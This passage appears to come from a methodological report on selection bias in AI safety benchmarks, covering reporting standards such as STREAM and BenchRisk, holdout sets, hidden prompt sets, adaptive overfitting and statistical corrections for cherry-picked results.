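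Reporting standards can help readers see whether a test battery was preregistered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A low score on these benchmarks is reassuring, so selection in the developer's favour would keep the items that the model gets wrong.

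For full credit, a developer that used only part of a longer test must give the original number of items and explain how it chose the subset. It must state the number of runs and whether it set its score thresholds before or after the test. It must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it preregistered that interpretation. Developers may change an interpretation after registering it, but McCaslin and colleagues want them to acknowledge the change. Another criterion is that developers report results under alternative test conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking.

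McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. A developer that reported keeping only the items its model got wrong and preregistering nothing could still earn full credit on those two points. The criteria also do not require developers to list benchmarks they ran but left out, although developers must describe any other important evidence behind their conclusions.

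Such disclosure would still improve on current practice. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assesses benchmarks with a scoring system called BenchRisk, which lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against them. One of the 57 is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which would let them pick the best result. A benchmark gets credit for restricting such runs. It also gets credit if its creators check whether a model that helped write the prompts has an unfair advantage and, if it does, remove the machine-written prompts.

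BenchRisk depends heavily on judgement and trust. Five reviewers separately assessed the same benchmark, and all of them agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. McGregor and colleagues plan to accept a benchmark creator's word that a measure is in place, without asking for evidence.

### What a fixed plan cannot prevent

Designers often know how earlier versions of a model scored. Suppose a developer takes the split pool from the earlier calculations, keeps the items that the old version passed on one run, and freezes them before testing a new version. If the new version has the same strengths and weaknesses, it will pass about 90% of these items on its first run, compared with 80% of fresh ones. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the new version will pass 80% of both. Most updates probably fall in between. A plan should therefore give the date the designers froze the battery and name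 every model whose results they had seen when they chose the items.

A developer can also change a plan quietly. Chen and colleagues recorded checksums of the models' responses before grading them. A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. If a developer published a secure checksum of its plan and battery before the test, outsiders who later received the files could confirm that they were the originals. The items could stay secret until then. But a checksum cannot show that there was only one plan, so a developer could register five and mention only the one that went well, unless outsiders can see every registered plan.

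A fixed battery becomes less reliable over time, especially if it is public, because developers can train on its items. BenchRisk rates 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they guard against this, and 24 of them score 28 or less. The exceptions are AILuminate (75) and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles (52), which both withhold test material from developers. AILuminate's high score deserves some caution because at least one of its creators also helped create BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues attribute most of the low scores to academic researchers publishing their data so that others can reproduce the results.

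Replacing items on a schedule keeps a battery current. Chen and colleagues freeze and number each version of their in-house professional benchmarks, then periodically replace the items that have become too easy. Comparisons within a version stay fair, but removing easy items tends to lower scores on the next version. A developer can measure how much of a drop comes from the new items by running the same model on both versions.

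## How do holdout sets guard against the bias, and when do they stop working?

Evaluators often need to see some results before they can finalize a battery. For example, they may not notice that a scoring rule mislabels partial answers until they have run a model. A *holdout set* lets them fix such problems and still report a fair pass rate. It consists of items they set aside before selection begins and use only for the final scoring.

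Suppose the candidate pool contains 400 harmful requests. Before running any model, the evaluator randomly splits the pool into two halves of 200 and sets one aside as the holdout. The evaluator then runs the model on the other half and uses the results to edit the battery and its scoring rule as often as necessary. Once both are final, the evaluator runs the model once on every holdout request and reports that score. If the model refuses 80% of such requests, the expected holdout score is 80%, even if the score on the edited half has risen to 98%.

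The evaluator has to split the requests before dropping any that the model fails. If the evaluator runs all 400 requests, drops the failures and then splits the rest, both halves contain only requests the model has already passed, so the score on the holdout half is likely to be too high as well.

### What the holdout score measures

An untouched holdout estimates the pass rate for the whole candidate pool, not for the battery the evaluator chose. In the example, the pass rate is 98% for the edited half and 80% for the pool.

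Sometimes an evaluator has good reason to narrow the test after seeing some results. In the earlier example, the model refuses a far larger share of requests in English than in other languages, and the evaluator might decide to test only English. This rule depends on the wording of a request, so the evaluator can apply it to the holdout before running the model. The holdout score is then a fair estimate for English requests, as long as the report describes it that way. An evaluator can apply the rule "keep the request if the model passed it" only after running the model, and using it on the holdout gives a score of 100% and restores all of the bias.

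Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that a holdout can greatly overstate a predictor's accuracy if it was also used to choose the predictor's inputs. They simulated an analyst predicting a yes-or-no label from 10,000 attributes, all random numbers unrelated to the label, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, and kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was large enough, and in the same direction, in both sets. A simple predictor built from 500 of these attributes was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout.

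A rough calculation reproduces this figure. By chance, about 3,170 attributes meet the standard in the working data, and about 500 of them meet it again in the holdout. The holdout correlations of those 500 average about 0.015 instead of zero. Together, these 500 small errors in the same direction raise the holdout accuracy to about 63%. If the analyst had chosen attributes from the working data alone, the expected holdout accuracy would have been 50%.

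An evaluator who has only dropped items and still has the first-run results for all 400 requests does not need a holdout. The pass rate over all 400 is just as fair as the holdout's and more precise, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points instead of 2.8. A holdout is worthwhile when the results have led to changes that putting the items back would not undo, such as the developer training the model on the failures or the evaluator adjusting the scoring rule until more responses passed.

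### A holdout from the same pool

When a pool of test items is split at random, both halves have the same faults. Han and Takahashi (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Safety Direction Adapter*, which tests a patch for open models that have become less safe after further training for a particular task. The patch is a small change to a model's weights, meant to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. They used about 60% of the prompts in each of 15 public benchmarks to build the patch and scored the patched models on the other 40%. The average safety score rose by about 8.5 points across eight models from the Llama family.

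No prompt appears on both sides of the split, but Han and Takahashi caution that both sides come from the same benchmarks, so the scores measure "within-suite generalization" and not transfer to other kinds of prompt. They also have some evidence that the choice of prompts matters. The patch had side effects on general ability and on answering harmless requests, and on some models, replacing only the harmless prompts used to build it could turn gains into losses or losses into gains.

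A holdout doesn't guard against problems that affect the whole pool it comes from. If a model trained on a public benchmark, it has probably seen the held-out items as well as the ones used for selection. The same limit applied in Young's study, although nobody there selected items by their results. The guardrails did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, but they would have scored about as well on a random half of the public prompts as on the full set. If someone filtered the pool by other models' refusals, as in the Japanese medical benchmark, the holdout comes from the filtered pool too.

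If a pool contains several versions of the same request, a random split can put them on different sides. With three versions of each request and an even split, 75% of the holdout requests have at least one other version in the other half. This does no harm if the evaluator only dropped items. But if the developer trained the model on the failures, the holdout score will partly reflect what the model learned from near-copies. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split avoids the problem.

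### Hidden prompt sets

A holdout works better if the people who want a high score never see it, because they then cannot train on the prompts or delete the ones their model fails. Some organisations therefore keep their test prompts secret and run the tests themselves. The main example in safety is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons.

Readers cannot see hidden prompts either, so they have to trust whoever holds them. Wohnig and colleagues object that the curator of a private benchmark alone decides who can take the test, when the tasks change and how to score the answers. Outsiders can't tell whether a good result reflects the model or favourable curation. A curator who quietly removed the prompts that a sponsor's model failed would inflate the score as much as a developer who did the same.

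Wohnig and colleagues propose a shared testing platform to reduce this dependence on trust. Item writers would publish checksums of the questions and answers beforehand, and later reveal a random sample for others to inspect. In every round, the platform would retire and replace a fixed share of the questions. Researchers could study the retired questions, but these would no longer count toward new scores.

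A small random sample can expose widespread faults. If 5% of the items are scored incorrectly, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the sample can only include items that entered the battery, so a curator who dropped unwelcome items before publishing the checksums would still pass the inspection. To prevent this, the checksums should cover the whole candidate pool and the list of exclusions.

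Testing a model can also expose the hidden prompts. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them sends every prompt to the developer, who could find it in the server logs. Wohnig and colleagues want models to run in a sealed environment instead, which would require developers to hand over the model or give the testers secure access to it. Without such an environment, a cautious curator should assume that a developer has seen any prompt its model has answered.

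### Wear from repeated use

A developer can learn something about a holdout's prompts from the scores, even if every prompt stays secret. The first score is a fair estimate. If the developer then tests more versions and reports the best score, that score will tend to be too high, as in the earlier example of choosing among ten versions.

The damage is modest if the developer lists all the versions before seeing any holdout scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit. If *k* versions each run on the same *n* items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than *ε* is at most

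2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

Setting this chance to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the margin that covers all *k* scores at once:

*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

The table shows the margin in percentage points at 95% confidence, where *δ* is 0.05.

| Items in the holdout | 1 version | 100 versions | 10,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

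These margins are conservative because they hold for any pass rate. For a single model that passes 80% of 1,000 items, the usual margin is 2.5 points, not 4.3. The margin in the table grows slowly with the number of versions. With 1,000 items, testing 100 versions instead of one adds about two points. Keeping the margin at 4.3 points with 100 versions takes about 2,250 items.

The formula applies to choices among models, instructions or scoring rules. It does not cover dropping items from the holdout.

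### When each choice reacts to the last score

Developers rarely list their versions in advance. They test one, look at the score, and decide what to change. The next version then depends on the holdout items, so the formula no longer applies.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit a list of answers and receive a score. Suppose the answers are all yes or no. The attacker submits many random lists and keeps the ones that were right more than half the time. The attacker then submits a final list that gives, for each question, the majority answer among the lists kept. The attacker has learned nothing about the subject, so the final list would be right only half the time on other questions. But its score on these questions is too high by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of random lists and *n*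 is the number of questions. For lists fixed in advance, the error grows only with √(ln(*k*)/*n*).

With 1,000 questions, a rough calculation puts the final score at about 57% after 100 random lists and 71% after 1,000. If the attacker had instead fixed 1,000 lists in advance and submitted the best one, its score would be at most about seven points too high, at 95% confidence. The attack does better because each list that scored above half did so by chance on these questions, and the majority vote combines those small advantages.

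A guardrail also gives a yes-or-no answer to each request. Its developer could accidentally do something similar by testing many small changes on the same holdout and combining all those that raised the score. A chatbot's developer has less freedom, because no one can set its response to each hidden prompt separately. The 71% is therefore closer to a worst case than to the result of ordinary development.

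*The Generic Holdout* expresses the same difference in terms of how many questions an analyst can ask of *n* items before the answers become unreliable. That number can grow exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but it grows only in proportion to *n* if each question may depend on the earlier answers.

### Releasing less information

The organisation that holds the items can make a holdout last longer by giving out less information about it. In the *reusable holdout*, designed by Dwork and colleagues, the developer can do anything with a working set, but only a program has access to the holdout. For each new version, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the working-set score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The program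 also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering after a fixed number of large differences.

The program would immediately expose a battery of passed items. If the edited half scores 98% and the holdout 80%, it returns a figure close to 80%. If the two scores are close, the developer learns very little about the holdout and can keep testing. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment on random data with a threshold of 4 points, the program prevented the false 63% result, although its answers could still be off by up to 4 points.

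The mathematical guarantee is much harder to use than the method. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem, scoring 100 versions to within 5 points at 95% confidence, while allowing for ten large differences, would take about 55 million holdout items. They did not intend the proof's settings for direct use and chose looser ones for their experiment. An evaluator who also uses looser settings, with a few thousand items, may get useful protection but not the guarantee.

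Answering only yes or no reveals even less, and Dwork and colleagues analyse this option too. Suppose a testing organisation has 1,000 hidden requests, tells the developer only whether the latest version reached 90%, and stops testing at the first yes. The developer has heard only "no" before submitting each version, so it could in principle have listed all the versions in advance, and the limit for fixed choices applies. If a version reaches 90% within 100 attempts, its true pass rate is above about 83.6%, with 95% confidence. This limit no longer applies if the organisation also reveals how close each version came.

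The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for public leaderboards, shows a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the scores it shows. If the margin is 2 points and the displayed score is 80%, a version that scores 81.1% leaves the display at 80%, and one that scores 82.7% raises it to 82%. An entrant cannot accumulate many small lucky gains, because most of them are never displayed. The error in the best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

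Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Under their attack, its error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random lists. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a contest on the competition website Kaggle. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest had little overfitting, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already reliable. The protection is weaker if an entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

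### Little overfitting in 120 competitions

Reusing holdout sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits the test items into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

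Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of them, the average gap between public and private scores was under two points, and the public score was about as likely to be higher as lower. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the public and private test sets were not random halves of the same data, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting was more visible but still typically under one point.

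A competition to predict voting outcomes drew 35,247 submissions and showed no noticeable gap between scores on its public and private parts. The public part had 249,344 items, and for a set that large, the formula for fixed choices gives a margin of only about half a point. A speech recognition contest was a harder test because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. Its best entries did slightly better on the private part than on the public one.

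One possible reason is that most entrants only check whether they have beaten their previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who looks only for clear improvements in effect follows the Ladder's rule voluntarily. Kaggle entrants also know that the private part of the test data will decide the winner, so they gain nothing by overfitting to the public part. A developer who reports a score on a safety holdout often faces no such second test.

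Safety test sets also tend to be much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, while AdvBench has 520 prompts. With 520 items and 100 versions fixed in advance, the margin is already 8.9 points. The results from Roelofs and colleagues are good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little harm, but they don't cover item selection, because Kaggle entrants cannot remove the questions they get wrong.

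### When nobody kept a holdout

Many evaluators will discover the bias only after they have edited the battery. If they still have the first-run results for every candidate item, they can report the pass rate over the whole pool. If they also changed the scoring rule, they should apply the final rule to every response, including those to the dropped items.

If only the passed items survive, nobody can correct the bias without making assumptions about what the developer dropped. Suppose a developer has 160 requests, all of which the model refused. The pass rate on the original pool was 80% if the developer dropped 40 failures, but only 10% if it dropped 1,440.

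Re-running the 160 requests gives only an upper limit on the original pool's average pass rate, which could be far lower. Requests that the model always fails never enter the battery, so the developer could have dropped any number of them without changing the pass rate on the re-run.

Researchers face a similar problem when developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a report that Meta tested 27 variants on a public comparison platform before releasing Llama 4. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many variants a developer could have tested before its claim to beat a rival loses statistical support.

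How much selection inflates the best score depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. Near-identical variants offer little to choose from, so under the correlations Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants may inflate the best score no more than 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. For each assumed correlation, their method gives the maximum number of variants a developer could have tested without the claim losing support, rather than a single corrected score. Of 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, 391 lack statistical support even if each developer tested only one variant. One of the other three loses support if the developer tested three or more.

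The same approach works for dropped items. If a developer has 160 passed requests and claims a pass rate of at least 90%, the claim holds only if the developer dropped no more than 17 failures. For a claim of 95%, the limit is eight. Accounting for chance variation would make these limits stricter. A reader still can't tell how many requests the developer dropped, but can consider whether a number that low is plausible.

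### Corrections for picking a winner

Other recent methods correct the winning candidate's score when the losing candidates are available. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, consider developers who try many ways of instructing a model and report the one that scores best. After the search, the developer freezes a shortlist of instruction sets and obtains a separate pool of items. Their method, SIREN, repeatedly splits that pool at random, uses one part to weight the instruction sets, and scores the weighted mix on the other part. It averages the results over all the splits and calculates a confidence interval.

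SIREN's estimate is for the weighted mix, not for the single best set of instructions. In the main experiments, the weights are nearly equal. Two sets of instructions that score 80% and 90% would get weights of about 47.5% and 52.5%, so the estimate would be close to their plain average. If one set really is better, the estimate understates how well it would do alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can differ from the performance of the instructions a developer would use.

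In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the top model's score on a leaderboard is luck. They draw thousands of random samples of the benchmark's tasks, each smaller than the full set, and rank the models again on each sample. The leader in a sample usually scores higher there than on the full benchmark. They average this excess, scale it down to allow for the smaller samples, and subtract the result from the top score.

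Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test from the earlier examples, it lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That drop is about the same size as a typical gain in the benchmark's top score, which rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

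Both methods correct for bias from choosing among models or instructions, but not for bias from choosing items. They assume that the items are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, so they cannot detect that someone has removed the ones a model fails. Suppose a developer deletes every item its model fails, so that the model scores 100%. In the leaderboard method, the model also scores 100% in every random sample, so the adjustment is zero. SIREN also misses the filtering if the developer has removed every item the model fails under any set of instructions on the shortlist, because each set then scores 100% in both parts of every split.
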